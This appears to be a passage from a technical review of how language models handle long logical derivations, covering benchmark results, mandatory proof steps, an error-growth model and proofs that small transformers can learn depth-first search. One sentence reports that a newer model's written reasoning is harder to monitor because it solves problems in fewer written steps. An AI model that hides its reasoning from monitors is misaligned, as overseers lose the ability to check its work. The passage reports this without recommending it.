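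Depth labels can also overstate how much reasoning a problem requires. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, point out that a generator can build a problem around a five-step proof without checking whether a shorter one exists. They count mandatory steps, which occur in every proof that a given set of rules allows. Depth-5 questions average 4.7 mandatory steps in ProofWriter but only 2.1 in FLD×2, another synthetic test set. In ProverQA, the set that Canoğlu and Qara used to test Hybrid Reasoning, 54% of the hard problems need fewer premises than their published reasoning cites.

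Juran and colleagues then generated 600 English problems with 1 to 20 mandatory steps and no shortcuts. A model had to say whether a statement follows from the premises, contradicts them or does neither. The table shows accuracy on problems where a proof or disproof exists.

| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
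| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |

gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, failed in the same way as the models in PROLONG. It nearly always answered "neither", and in every error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the premise it reported missing was in the text. Its accuracy also fell with the number of steps when the number of premises was similar, so length alone doesn't explain the failures.

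DeepSeek-V4-Flash's perfect score is consistent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's collapse in PROLONG. A proof with 20 mandatory steps is about the size of a depth-4 proof in PROLONG, and the four open models averaged 98% at that depth. Strong models of 2026 can reliably keep track of tens of steps but begin to have trouble at hundreds or thousands.

Some errors in tests of this kind come from the English wording. FLD×2 often states a general rule with "some", as in "Some man is unplanned if ...", and models tended to read such sentences as about one particular man. When Juran and colleagues replaced the word with "every" or its equivalent in 161 problems, accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss-120b and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though both gains are of borderline statistical significance.

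Their training experiments suggest another possible source of the drift. They trained a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict the answer directly, without written reasoning. After training on deep proofs alone, it answered "neither" for half of the provable or disprovable problems in FLD×2. When it gave a definite answer, it was as accurate as models trained on other mixtures. Adding short proofs to the training data prevented the problem. It is unknown whether the same thing happens in much larger reasoning models.

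### A fixed horizon, and the newer models

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the limit on long derivations lies in the architecture. In their main test, a model must find a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of items into another. Without tools, accuracy across twelve models fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 moves, while tools raised it to 76–94%. Training a model on examples of the best length improved it by less than one percentage point. They propose that the error at each step grows as the derivation gets longer:

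error at step d = ε + g × d

Their values for GPT-4o, an older model, are about 0.02 for ε and 0.001 for g. The chance of completing 22 moves without a mistake is then about 50%, compared with 64% if the error rate stayed at 2%.

GPT-5.5 did well on PROLONG proofs of more than 1,500 steps. Although the tasks differ, this makes a fixed limit of about 31 steps unlikely for current models. PROLONG's own figures come from models released between February and April 2026, so they are also not direct evidence about newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The closest evidence on newer models comes from tests of narrower abilities.

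One of these abilities is retrieval. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, scored 100% on a test of finding one of eight similar items in 256,000 to 512,000 tokens of text, up from 91.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At up to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. Better retrieval should help on PROLONG, since length accounted for almost half of the accuracy lost in the shared-program test, but the retrieval test doesn't measure whether a model can combine what it retrieves.

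A closer match is GraphWalks, which fills the prompt with a graph and, in one version, asks which nodes a breadth-first search would reach. According to Anthropic figures relayed by Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored an F1 of 91.1 with 256,000 tokens of graph and 79.4 with a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. The search is trivial for a program, but Mythos 5, a mid-2026 model, still scored about 12 points lower on the larger graphs.

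Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better than earlier models at serial tasks, such as following a chain of lookups, when it must answer without written reasoning. This could help with proofs too long to write out, but it also makes the text a poorer record of the proof. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because the model can solve problems in fewer written steps.

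A model that writes out its reasoning can invent a notation that suits the task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how that model played unfamiliar games by recording their mechanics as logical rules and tracking the state in its own shorthand. These rules resemble a small knowledge base, but the model applied them without a prover.

A proof of several thousand steps also requires a model to be consistent on easy operations, and an average score can hide inconsistency. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on elementary tasks in groups of four similar prompts. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but the chance of answering all four prompts in a group correctly four times each averaged 85.8%. Most errors involved images, and only two of the 136 groups test logical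 deduction, so the result is weak evidence about proofs in particular.

### What transformers can provably learn about search

None of these tests shows whether a transformer could learn a reliable search procedure from the right training. Two theoretical papers from 2026 prove that small transformers can learn one under strong assumptions. Both study depth-first search, the strategy that Prolog uses.

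In Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, the prompt lists the edges of a graph and names a start and a target. The model then writes the nodes it visits, one at a time. A transformer consists of layers, and in each layer several attention heads collect information from other parts of the text. Ma and Sojoudi show how two layers can carry out the search with two heads that compete:

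1. The forward head gives a high score to every node that the current node leads to, and cancels the score of any node already visited.
2. The backtracking head gives a lower score to the node from which the search arrived.
3. The model moves to the node with the highest score, so it goes back only when no unvisited neighbour remains.

A one-layer model can do the same task only if it is far larger. On dense graphs with N nodes, the product of its number of heads, width and numerical precision must grow in proportion to N², compared with N log N for the two-layer design.

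For their learning result, Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and trained only the parts of the second that determine where each head attends. The training data were correct search traces on a single small graph, with its nodes renamed in every possible way. They chose the starting values carefully, because under one common convention the backtracking head never switches on if those values are all equal. Under these assumptions, they proved that gradient flow, an idealised form of ordinary gradient training, drives the error towards zero on every graph with the same number of nodes. A numerical check on 300 random graphs of 16 nodes was consistent with this. The last cases the model got right were those in which the current node also has an edge back to where the search came from, since both heads then favour going back.

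More layers let the model look ahead before it moves. With k layers, where k is at least 3, the model can tell whether a neighbour leads to the target within a total of

look-ahead = 1 + 2^(k − 3) steps

This gives 2 steps for three layers, 5 steps for five layers and 129 steps for ten layers. Ma and Sojoudi constructed these deeper models by hand and did not show that training produces them. The construction also lets every token attend to the whole text, whereas a language model's tokens normally attend only to earlier ones. Looking ahead also does not guarantee a shorter search in the worst case.

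Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, train a model without example searches. The model explores a tree that it can't see in advance, moving down to a child or up to the parent, and gets a reward only if it reaches a hidden goal. It also ends up with two cooperating heads. One records which children the model has tried, and the other detects failure and sends the model back up. Training starts on trees of depth 1, where the model learns to leave a failed leaf and avoid repeating a move. On trees of depth 2, it learns to leave a node whose children have all failed. The resulting policy works on deeper trees.

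If some branches are more likely to contain the goal and the reward shrinks with time, the model learns to try the likelier branches first, which gives the shortest expected search. A next-step model offers the same benefit in proof search, but here the model learns the order and the backtracking together.

Yang and colleagues also simplify their setup a great deal. Their transformer has only a few trainable matrices, every non-leaf node of the tree has the same number of children, and the attempt ends immediately if the model repeats a move. The environment also labels failed leaves as failures.

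That last assumption matters most for PROLONG, where a model has to determine for itself whether a fact is missing and often wrongly concludes that one is. Finding a path also corresponds to proofs in which each rule has one condition, such as a chain of relations in a knowledge graph. Most rules over a knowledge base have several conditions with shared variables, and neither paper proves that a transformer can learn to handle such rules.
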